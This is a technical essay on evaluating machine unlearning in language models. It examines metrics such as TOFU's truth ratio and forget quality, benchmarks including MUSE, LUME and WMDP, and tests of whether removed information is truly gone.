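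The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of unrelated task. An update trained on chess would make any instruction-tuning transfer look impressive, while one trained on poetry would be a fair test. Wu and colleagues already used GSM8K as the contrast when they compared logit shifts, so a delta model trained on GSM8K, with the same number of examples and the same α, would be the natural control for their win rates too. Only the gain beyond that control could be attributed to the instruction data.

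A model can score well above zero on IFEval without any pretraining. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their adaptation methods to a version of OLMo 3 7B with random weights, its best score was 26.6% on IFEval, compared with 1.1% on GSM8K. This is another reason to test all the models on unseen constraint types as well, such as those in IFBench.

The remaining control is to make style irrelevant to the score. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can let every model choose only among the valid answers, so that none loses points for rambling. Kung and Peng did this for two instruction-tuned models. Their own model's classification score rose from 44.3% to 47.1%, while T0's rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, so T0 overtook it. The same restriction on the untouched, transferred and directly tuned models would show how much of a gain came only from producing valid answers. For mathematics,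 the evaluator should give the untouched model worked examples, and the scoring program should accept the right number however the model presents it.

A gain that passes these tests may still be narrower than the benchmark's name implies. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train six models on questions about dates, durations and the order of events. Average accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the dataset used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on a different dataset meant to test the same kind of reasoning. Differences in how the models wrote dates can't explain this, because the scoring treated equivalent dates as equal. One dataset is multiple-choice and the other isn't, so the format may have limited how much carried over. Either way, evaluators should find the gain on at least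 two benchmarks, built by different people in different formats, before saying that a transfer moved "mathematical reasoning" or "coding ability".

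## Measuring forgetting against a model that never saw the data

Wu and colleagues tested unlearning with Cross-model Control (CMC) on TOFU's fictional authors. They used three of the benchmark's scores but did not compare their results with a retain-only model. Adding that comparison changes what their results mean.

### How TOFU scores an answer

TOFU's three forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors and contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and some title words for each author. In an early draft without these details, most authors had birth years in the 1970s and most book titles used words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could have guessed much about such authors without training on data about them.

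TOFU's probability score measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer:

probability score = P(answer | question)^(1 / number of tokens in the answer)

The exponent stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.35, but its score is 0.9.

ROUGE-L recall compares the text that the model actually writes with the correct answer:

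ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared sequence / words in the correct answer

The shared words need not be adjacent. For the invented geology writer, the correct answer is "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre." After offset unlearning, the system built by Huang and colleagues wrote "Hina Ameen works primarily in the genre of mythology." Five of the correct answer's eight words appear in this output in the same order ("Hina", "Ameen", "primarily", "the" and "genre"), so it scores 0.63 even though it gets the only fact wrong. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenUnlearning* that high ROUGE scores on TOFU can reflect such templates rather than knowledge.

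The truth ratio avoids this problem by comparing answers that share a template:

truth ratio (R) = average probability score of the wrong answers / probability score of the paraphrased right answer

TOFU uses a paraphrase of the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers for each question. For a question about another invented author's genre, the paraphrased right answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance".

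Suppose that, before unlearning, a model gives the right answer a score of 0.60 and the wrong answers an average of 0.30, so R is 0.50. Unlearning then lowers the two scores to 0.02 and 0.006. The model is now very unlikely to write any of these answers, so its probability score and ROUGE would both suggest success. But R has fallen to 0.30, because the right answer was twice as likely as the average wrong one and is now 3.3 times as likely. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities could pick out the right answer more easily than before.

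### Four versions of the truth ratio

On the forget set, a higher R is better, at least until it reaches the retain-only model's value. However, researchers use the name "truth ratio" for several formulas, and for some of them a lower value is better. The table applies four of these formulas to the example above and to a case where the model prefers the wrong answers.

| Version | Right answer twice as likely | Right answer 3.3 times as likely | Wrong answers twice as likely |
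|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| The smaller of R and 1/R | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 − R, but never below 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Right / (right + wrong) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Maini and colleagues' paper uses R for the forget set and 1 − R for material the model should still know. According to Dorna and colleagues, TOFU's forget-set score is actually the smaller of R and 1/R. A discussion on TOFU's code page, *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*, covers the same discrepancy. One participant defends the code's version because a model that avoids the right answer also reveals information. But under that version, a score of 0.50 could mean that the model prefers the right answer or that it prefers wrong ones.

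In this version, even a model that knows nothing won't usually reach 1. If R happens to be 0.75 on half the questions and 1.33 on the other half, the average score is 0.75, although the model has no overall preference. A participant in the same discussion measured 0.76 for Phi, a small base model that had never seen TOFU.

Dorna and colleagues use the version in the last row because they want a score that rises with knowledge. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, point out that earlier papers often use one name for both R and 1 − R. A reader who sees only a truth ratio of 0.30 therefore can't tell whether the model has forgotten anything.

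### Over-forgetting in Cross-model Control

Here are the forget-set scores for Llama 2 13B. The last row comes from Huang and colleagues, who retrained the model without the forget set. The other rows come from Wu and colleagues.

| Model | ROUGE | Probability | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Unlearned by direct tuning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| With offset unlearning | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
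| With CMC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Wu and colleagues mark lower scores as better in all three columns, so CMC ranks best in each. Compared with the retrained model, however, CMC forgets too much. The retrained model still gives a typical token of the correct answer a probability of about 15%, while CMC lowers it to less than 0.5%, so even words repeated from the question become unlikely.

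A ROUGE score that rounds to 0.00 is also suspicious. An answer that only repeated the author's name would score higher, and so would many refusals, since they often share a word such as "the" with the correct answer. The model may be writing broken text, although very short refusals could also score this low.

The truth ratio seems to have moved in the wrong direction, from 0.20 below the retrained model's value to 0.37 below it. Lower can't be better here, because the retrained model is the target and its truth ratio is higher than that of a model that had forgotten nothing.

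The same scoring is unfair to offset unlearning. Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until their system's ROUGE (0.38) was close to the retrained model's (0.39), yet Wu and colleagues treat this as a worse result than 0.00 in their table. CMC preserved far more knowledge of the retained authors, so it may still be the better method overall.

Part of the cause is probably the training objective, called gradient difference:

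loss = error on the retain set − error on the forget set

Training can always reduce this loss by making the forget-set answers less likely, even after they are as unlikely as they would be under the retain-only model. Wu and colleagues trained the delta model for 20 passes through the data and their directly tuned models for only five. The directly tuned models also ended with ROUGE and probability close to zero, so the transfer alone can't explain the low scores.

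Dorna and colleagues found the same problem when they applied gradient difference to a model's own weights. On their forgetting score, where 0 means nothing was forgotten, the gradient-difference model scored 0.97 and a retain-only model scored 0.31. They also measured privacy with attacks that try to work out which texts were in the training data. The retain-only model scored 1.00, the original model 0.10 and the gradient-difference model 0.003. Over-forgetting was worse for privacy than doing nothing, presumably because an attacker can tell that a person's details were removed if the model is abnormally bad at them.

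CMC lowered the truth ratio by similar amounts on all three models (0.18 on Llama 2 7B, 0.17 on Llama 2 13B and 0.19 on Mistral 7B), and ROUGE and probability fell to 0.00 on each. This is an impressive demonstration that a delta model can carry a change from one model to another, but the change doesn't look like the one that retraining would produce. Users might get closer by lowering α, which Wu and colleagues recommend to balance forgetting and retention, but they would need a retain-only model to know how far to lower it.

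This reading is uncertain because the retrained model came from another team's training run, and a retain-only model trained with Wu and colleagues' own settings might score a few points differently. The CMC paper also doesn't state which of the three forget sets it used. The choice of set probably matters little for ROUGE, since Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of the benchmark's fictional authors.

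Which version of the truth ratio Wu and colleagues used matters more. If they used R, or the smaller of R and 1/R, the score moved away from the reference. If they used 1 − R, a score of 0.29 would mean that R had risen to at least 0.71, close to the retrained model's value, and a lower score would indeed be better. They write that they follow TOFU's settings, which use 1 − R only for the other question sets.

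Their row for offset unlearning also matches one in Huang and colleagues' paper on all 12 scores after rounding, so they probably copied it. That paper uses a forget set of 10 authors and treats a higher truth ratio as better, so the column probably marks the wrong direction as better for at least this entry. This doesn't prove how they calculated CMC's own score, which only their code could show. The evidence of over-forgetting from ROUGE and probability doesn't depend on that calculation.

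### Model utility and forget quality

TOFU summarises a model's performance in two numbers. Model utility covers what the model should still know. It combines the probability score, ROUGE and 1 − R on each of three question sets (retained authors, real authors and general facts) using the harmonic mean:

model utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

A single bad score lowers the harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the average is 0.81 but the model utility is 0.48.

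Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retain-only model's. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio because raw probabilities can vary between retain-only models that differ only in random seed. For any value x, each model has a share of questions on which its truth ratio is x or lower. D is the largest difference between the two models' shares across all values of x. If 60% of the unlearned model's truth ratios are at or below 0.5, compared with 30% of the retain-only model's, D is at least 0.30.

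The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns D into a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing a gap this large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions for each model, Maini and colleagues' formula simplifies to

p ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

This p-value is the forget quality. A value close to 1 means the test found little difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means they differ.

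CMC has no forget quality score, because calculating one requires a retain-only model. An average truth ratio can't replace the score, because a model that strongly favours the right answer on half the questions and strongly avoids it on the rest could have the same average as a model with no strong preference on any question.

### The trouble with a p-value

The formula depends on the number of questions, so the same gap gives very different forget quality on TOFU's three forget sets. The table's middle columns follow from the formula, and the last two show p-values that Maini and colleagues measured for two versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained on all the authors and one trained on none.

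| Forget set | Questions | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 | p for a gap of 0.30 | p, trained on all | p, trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.055 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.03 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

The model trained on all the authors has forgotten nothing in any of these tests. Its p-values imply gaps of about 0.45, 0.41 and 0.33, so the gap is smallest in the test where forget quality is worst by 15 orders of magnitude.

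The model in the last column has never seen the invented authors, so it can't leak anything about them, yet its forget quality is below 0.05 on the two larger sets. It does differ from the retain-only model, which has learned from the other authors how TOFU's answers usually read. So a low forget quality doesn't necessarily mean that a model remembers the forget set.

A high forget quality doesn't prove that the unlearned model matches the model that never saw the data, either, and it is weak evidence of successful unlearning when the test uses few questions. With 40 questions, the share of low truth ratios could be almost 30 percentage points higher in the unlearned model, and the difference would still not be significant.

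The dependence on sample size also makes it hard to compare results between forget sets. Block and colleagues tested 11 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with five runs each. One of the better methods, NPO, averaged a forget quality of 0.79 on the 5% set and 0.19 on the 10% set. Most of this apparent decline could come from doubling the number of questions, since single runs with those p-values would have gaps of about 0.07 and 0.08.

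A user pointed out on TOFU's code page, in *For the forge10 task, the forget set should be 400 samples*, that a stored evaluation file for the 10% task covers only 300 of the 400 questions. A gap of 0.10 gives a p-value of 0.10 with 300 questions and 0.04 with 400, so the same model could pass or fail depending on how many questions the file covers.

The test also assumes that the two sets of truth ratios are independent, but both models answer the same questions. This tends to raise p-values, because a question with an easily guessed answer affects both models in the same way. This effect may help explain why Maini and colleagues got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when they compared retain-only models. An evaluator could avoid several of these problems by reporting D itself, along with the D between two retain-only models trained with different random seeds.

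Broken models can also score well on forget quality. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and so match the retain-only model's truth ratios. In Block and colleagues' results for the 5% set, the RMU method had a forget quality of 0.532 and a model utility of zero. IdkDPO, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, had almost the same forget quality (0.535) but a model utility of 0.545. Breaking a model doesn't guarantee a good score, though, as a version of Llama 2 7B with random weights scored about as badly as the model that had forgotten nothing. Evaluations therefore need to report forget quality alongside model utility, as Maini and colleagues intended.

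### Changing the reference answer

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the right answer goes into the truth ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 1% of the authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of p, so a value closer to zero is better. With TOFU's paraphrased answers, unlearning improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the same unlearned model scored −31.05.

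The model's output shows which result to believe. When asked about the parents of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model still repeated the training data word for word, answering that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

A forget quality of −5.03 is still a clear failure, since it means a p-value of about 0.00001. But the score improved greatly even though the model can still recite what it was meant to forget. The exact figures are also puzzling. With 40 questions per model, even two sets of truth ratios that don't overlap at all give a p-value of only about 10⁻²³, so −31.05 must come from more data points or a different logarithm. To judge whether the model has forgotten, the recited answers are better evidence than the size of the change in score.

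Maini and colleagues reasonably used paraphrases to test whether the model knew the fact and not just the sentence. But a retain-only model has never seen the original sentence, so if the unlearned model assigns that sentence a higher probability than the retain-only model does, the excess is a trace of the forget set that unlearning should remove. Running the test with both wordings takes little extra work and would detect both remaining knowledge of the fact and remaining memory of the sentence.

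It isn't entirely clear whether Wu and colleagues scored their models against the original answers or paraphrases. A footnote describes the test answers as paraphrases of the training data, but the models had ROUGE and probability scores of 0.99 or 1.00 before unlearning. They could hardly score so high on sentences they had not seen, so these two scores probably use the original answers.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

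Adding more reference answers would help only up to a point, since a model can express the same fact in countless ways. Cho and colleagues therefore propose a measure called FADE, which has no fixed reference answers. They sample 100 answers per question from the retain-only model and 100 from the unlearned model, then compare how likely each model finds them:

FADE = average of log(p_retain / p_unlearned) over the retain-only model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned / p_retain) over the unlearned model's answers

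Two identical models score zero. Because training is partly random, retain-only models trained with different seeds score above zero, so Cho and colleagues also compare these models with each other to set a realistic target.

One of their examples asks retain-only models for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an author in the forget set. One model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30% and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" about 15%. Two others, trained with different seeds, gave the dermatologist answer about 41% and 18%. These models weren't trained on the answer, but they make similar, plausible guesses.

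After unlearning with gradient difference, the objective that Wu and colleagues used, the model instead wrote only "and and and" or "narratives narratives narratives", and it gave the retain-only models' guesses practically zero probability. The model unlearned with IHL wrote "the the the the", even though it had nearly ideal forget quality on the 10% forget set and kept its model utility. So checking model utility as well as forget quality doesn't catch every broken model, because the damage may affect only questions about the forgotten authors.

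None of the five methods brought FADE down to the level of two retain-only models. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose as training went on, so the models became less like the target.

FADE has no upper limit, and answers to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate it, so a high score could come from leaked facts or from nonsense. It also penalises refusals. One of the unlearned models replied, "My understanding doesn't cover that subject." A retain-only model would rarely write this, so the reply counts as a failure, but the owner of private data might well prefer it to an invented profession. FADE is best read alongside the truth ratio and some sample answers.

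Evaluators could apply both FADE and forget quality to a logit method like CMC, because they can sample answers from the combined system and get a probability for every token. They would need a separate retain-only version of each receiving model, since two base models may give different answers about authors they were not trained on.

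## Other forgetting benchmarks and which metrics can be trusted

TOFU covers only invented authors and tests a model only by asking questions about them. Testing whether a model has forgotten a newspaper's articles, a person's phone number or hazardous biology requires other benchmarks, and researchers have published several since 2024. Dorna and colleagues have tested the metrics by checking whether each one distinguishes models that learned the data from models that did not.

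### News articles and novels

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. Its two forget sets are BBC articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. The retain sets are other BBC articles and pages from a Harry Potter fan site. The base models had not seen any of this material, so Lee and colleagues could add it by fine-tuning and train a retain-only model for each set.

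MUSE tests for verbatim memory by giving the model the start of a passage and using ROUGE to compare its continuation with the real one. It tests for knowledge with short questions about the text, and the answers are also scored with ROUGE. It also uses a membership inference attack to try to infer whether a text was in the training data.

The attack relies on a model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. It pairs each forget-set article with each article that the model wasn't trained on, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forget-set article has the higher loss. Suppose two forget-set articles have losses of 1 and 3, and two unseen articles have losses of 2 and 4. The forget-set article has the higher loss in only one of the four pairs (3 against 2), so the AUC is 0.25. An AUC of 0.5 means that loss doesn't help the attacker. An AUC near 0 means that the model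 still has the forget-set articles memorized, and one near 1 means that it predicts them abnormally badly, which also lets the attacker identify them. Many other papers instead count the pairs in which the forget-set article has the lower loss, so memorization gives an AUC near 1.

MUSE compares the AUC with that of the retain-only model:

privacy leakage = 100 × (unlearned AUC − retain-only AUC) / retain-only AUC

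The comparison matters because the forget set and the unseen texts may differ slightly by chance. On the news articles, the retain-only model's AUC was 0.47.

Results for gradient difference, the loss that Wu and colleagues used for CMC, show that the attack can detect a failure that the knowledge score misses. On Llama 2 7B, gradient difference lowered the knowledge score for the forgotten articles from 63.9 to 31.0, close to the retain-only model's 33.1. But its privacy leakage was 108.1, which implies an AUC of about 0.98, so an attacker could identify the deleted articles almost perfectly by looking for those with the highest loss. Llama 2 7B is also CMC's source model, but Lee and colleagues changed its weights instead of using an add-on.

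Low privacy leakage isn't enough to show that unlearning worked either. Plain gradient ascent had the lowest leakage of the eight methods on the news articles (5.2), but it scored zero on both the forgotten and the retained articles. When a model predicts all text badly, an attacker can learn little by comparing its predictions on different texts.

### Personal data

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines 393 machine-written short stories, 405 biographies of invented people and 589 Wikipedia biographies, with about half of each in the forget set. Each invented person has a date of birth, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a Social Security number from a range that no real person can have. The model must complete documents, scored with ROUGE, and answer questions such as "What is the birth date of John Smith?", scored by exact match.

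Exact matching suits personal identifiers, which *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally structured and uniquely defined. Nobody can infer a random phone number from other facts, so a retain-only model should almost never produce it, and the target score should be close to zero.

LUME's email addresses are an exception, because they all have the form firstname_lastname@me.com. A model trained only on the retained biographies could learn the pattern and answer correctly for people it had never seen. Email is one of five questions about each person, so a retain-only model might get up to 20% right, and a score of zero would then indicate over-forgetting.

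LUME has no retain-only model for comparison. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) say in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, their report on a competition that used the benchmark, that such a model would need new pretraining. That is true for the Wikipedia biographies, which were in the pretraining data. But the stories and invented people were added by fine-tuning, so a retain-only model for those would need only another fine-tuning run. The organisers withheld the final test data partly because a contestant could have retrained on the retain set and scored well.

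The competition combined three numbers:

final score = (task score + membership score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The task score is the harmonic mean of 12 results for forgetting and retention. The membership score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so it is highest when the AUC is 0.5. The membership score uses only the Wikipedia biographies, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could tell that an invented person's details had been in the training data. To exclude broken models, the organisers required 7B entries to keep at least 75% of their original MMLU accuracy. One entry had a final score of 0.711, higher than the winner's 0.706, but failed this requirement.

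The runner-up had the best task score of the five leading teams, 0.944, but a membership score of only 0.048. The organisers suggest that its method had not completely removed the information. The score could equally mean over-forgetting, because the formula treats an AUC of 0.024 the same as one of 0.976. Over-forgetting is more likely, judging by the team's own paper. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, merged two unlearned models, one of which had an AUC of 0.022 in local tests, a sign of over-forgetting on this benchmark's scale. Evaluators should publish the AUC itself so that readers can distinguish over-forgetting from incomplete removal.

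In those local tests, the merged model had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.501. But it answered "6 6 6 6" both when asked for a forgotten person's email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. MMLU accuracy reflected little of this damage, dropping only from 0.494 for the original model to 0.480, perhaps because MMLU only requires choosing among given answers.

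### Newer tests of personal identifiers

Benchmarks from 2026 differ in what they require a model to forget. *UnPII* (2026) uses invented personal data and reports the harmonic mean of forgetting, general usefulness and "generalizability". A model scores well on generalizability if it also forgets personal data from its training that was not in the forget set. In LUME, that could count as damage, because the model must remember the people in the retain set. UnPII's rule suits a developer who wants a model to stop giving out any personal data, while LUME's suits one who must answer a single person's deletion request.

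*LACUNA* (2026) covers email addresses, birth cities, driver's licences and phone numbers, with 100 profiles to forget and 100 to keep for each type. It trains 1B and 7B models to store the two groups in different, known weights, so an evaluator can check whether an unlearning method changed the right ones. This check can't be used on CMC, which adjusts logits and leaves the weights unchanged.

*PrivUn* (2026) measures how deeply a method has removed personal data from a model's layers, and finds that most methods produce only shallow forgetting. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tests whether models that handle images have forgotten an invented individual, using several routes to the same information. It acknowledges that stronger probing, or a route it did not include, might still recover some of that information.

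### Real people and hazardous knowledge

Dorna and colleagues describe two benchmarks that ask researchers to remove something an ordinary published model learned in pretraining. RWKU targets all of a model's knowledge about famous people. WMDP targets hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Neither defines a complete set of training texts to delete, so nobody can train a true retain-only model, even with unlimited computing power.

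In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) follow the usual procedure for WMDP. They train the model to forget a collection of specialist documents, then ask it related four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, counts as successful forgetting, and MMLU measures what the model retains.

The 25% target is clear but questionable. A model that had never read hazardous material could eliminate some wrong answers with ordinary biology knowledge, so it would probably score above 25%. A broken model that always chooses the same letter would score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

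*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of free-form answers from such a model. After unlearning with NPO, which trains a model to avoid the forget-set answers, a model replied to a question from WMDP's biology section with repeated symbols, but gave the information when asked in Spanish. Gradient difference produced nonsense for both the hazardous questions and those the model should still have been able to answer. Evaluators who use WMDP should read some free-form answers in more than one language.

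### Extraction strength and exact memorisation

Two metrics from research on memorisation test whether a model can reproduce an exact text.

exact memorisation = tokens the model predicts correctly / tokens in the answer

The model predicts each token from all the correct tokens before it, and a prediction counts if the model's most likely token is the right one.

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens the model must be given / tokens in the answer)

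Here the evaluator reveals the answer from the beginning, one token at a time, until the model can complete the rest exactly.

If a model has forgotten only the word "geology" in TOFU's answer "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre", it still predicts seven of the eight words correctly, so exact memorisation is 0.88, counting each word as a token. But the evaluator must reveal the first seven words before the model can finish the answer, so extraction strength is only 0.13, which better reflects the loss of the answer's key fact.

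However, the result depends on word order. If the answer began with "Geology" and the model needed only that word to complete the rest, extraction strength would be 0.88, even though the model had forgotten the same fact.

Zero isn't the right target for exact memorisation either. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU without 5% of the fictional authors. The model still correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the answers about those authors, given the correct words before each one.

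### Testing the metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU's 10% forget set. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts, written as the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, some on wrong answers or celebrity biographies. The models also differed in learning rate and training length.

A metric's faithfulness is its AUC for telling models that have the knowledge from models that don't. If the metric gives the higher score to the model with the knowledge in 90% of all possible pairs with one model from each group, its faithfulness is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

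The robustness tests start with about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues exclude any model that lost over 20% of its usefulness, and any that the metric under test doesn't consider to have forgotten. They then change the remaining models in ways that can bring hidden knowledge back. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, and relearning trains the model briefly on the forget set again. For each metric they compute

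Q = score before quantization / score after quantization

R = retain-only model's rise after relearning / unlearned model's rise after relearning

and cap both at 1. If quantization raises an unlearned model's score from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5, which suggests that the metric missed knowledge that was still there. If relearning raises the retain-only model's score by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, R is also 0.5. (The paper labels the scores in Q the other way round, but only this order fits its statement that higher values mean greater robustness.)

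The scores are combined in two steps:

robustness = harmonic mean of Q and R

overall = harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
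| Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The three metrics Wu and colleagues reported for CMC score between 0.70 and 0.73. The truth ratio result is for Dorna and colleagues' own version of that metric.

Membership inference is good at detecting whether a model has trained on the data, but quantizing the model often reverses the result. Dorna and colleagues therefore warn against relying on it alone. The probability of a paraphrased answer changes only slightly more than it should when the model relearns the data, but it is the least faithful of the 12 metrics.

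Small differences in the table mean little. With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the models are treated as independent. The robustness scores also come from a different selection of models for each metric, because the metric itself is used to select the models that have forgotten enough to be included.

The test also doesn't cover over-forgetting. Both groups of 30 consist of normally trained models, so a metric can be perfectly faithful without distinguishing a retain-only model from one that produces nonsense about the forget set. Extraction strength would very probably have been close to zero for CMC, whose combined system gives the correct tokens almost no probability. That score would have confirmed that the answers were gone from the output, but it wouldn't have shown that CMC had forgotten too much. An evaluator would also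 need the retain-only model's extraction strength to detect that.

Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need testing in more settings, since they used one 1B model and one dataset. ROUGE is at a disadvantage on TOFU because the answers are long and formulaic. It might do much better on questions with one- or two-word answers, such as those in MUSE.

### How the formula decides the ranking

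Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on the same model and forget set. Gradient difference's rank depends almost entirely on the formula that combines the three separate scores. The arithmetic means in the table are calculated from those scores. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Arithmetic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy |
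|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods by the harmonic mean, second by the arithmetic mean and first if privacy is left out. Leaving out privacy also puts the retain-only model, which is the ideal result, behind six of the eight methods, so that ranking rewards over-forgetting. The retain-only model's score without privacy is 0.47, calculated from its individual scores, but the paper's table repeats the 0.58 that includes privacy.

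The comparison may be somewhat unfair to gradient difference. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by its forgetting and utility scores, because measuring privacy requires a retain-only model, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Choosing this way favours settings that maximise forgetting, and gentler settings might have given better privacy.

Still, the problem extends beyond one small model. Kim and colleagues tested gradient difference on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its forget quality rounded to 0.00 for all three on both the 5% and 10% forget sets. On the 1% set, it was 0.70 for the 8B model and about 0.13 for the other two. Some of this difference between forget sets arises because they contain different numbers of questions.

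### The same test with images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, using MLLMU-Bench. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, scored highest overall of the 13 metrics, at 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.921 and the truth ratio at 0.896. Min-K%++, a membership inference attack, scored lowest, at 0.493.

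Chen and colleagues tested neither extraction strength nor exact memorisation, so their results don't contradict extraction strength's first place. The results do suggest that the ranking of the other metrics depends on the setting. For example, ROUGE's robustness to relearning was 0.48 in the text experiment and 0.964 here. But the truth ratio ranked third and Min-K%++ last in both experiments.

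One reason to trust the text experiment more is that *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found that models had not properly learned MLLMU-Bench's material before unlearning. Chen and colleagues' figures fit that finding. The fine-tuned model, which should know everything in the forget set, scored 0.687 on their combined measure of forgetting, close to the retain-only model's 0.696. A metric could easily look robust if there was little knowledge to recover. But the models had learned something, because comparing truth ratios with the retain-only model's separated the two groups almost perfectly, with a faithfulness of 0.991.

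Accuracy on classification questions had a faithfulness of only 0.604, not far above guessing. This is a reason for caution about WMDP, which also depends on choosing among fixed answers, although its model and questions are very different.

Chen and colleagues ranked ten unlearning methods by the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness. Gradient difference tied for first place with 0.647, ahead of the retain-only model's 0.638. Evaluators can catch this problem by calculating the retain-only model's combined score before they rank any methods. If another model can beat the retain-only model by forgetting more, the combined score doesn't measure how close a method comes to the goal.

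## Whether the information is gone or only hidden

A model that stops answering questions about its forget set may have lost the information, or it may still hold it without producing it. Some tests for hidden information need only the model's answers, while others need access to its weights or activations. All need a control, often a retain-only model.

### Asking in different words

An unlearning method trains on particular sentences, so the simplest test is to ask for the same fact in different words. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) applied this test to "Who's Harry Potter", a model whose developers had tried to make it forget the novels. The forgetting held up fairly well on the developers' own measure, but on trivia questions the model scored closer to the original model.

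Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, give a more extreme example. They trained a model to forget an invented author's genre, using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. But when they asked the same question in ordinary Hindi script, the likelihood was still 0.955, compared with 0.984 before unlearning.

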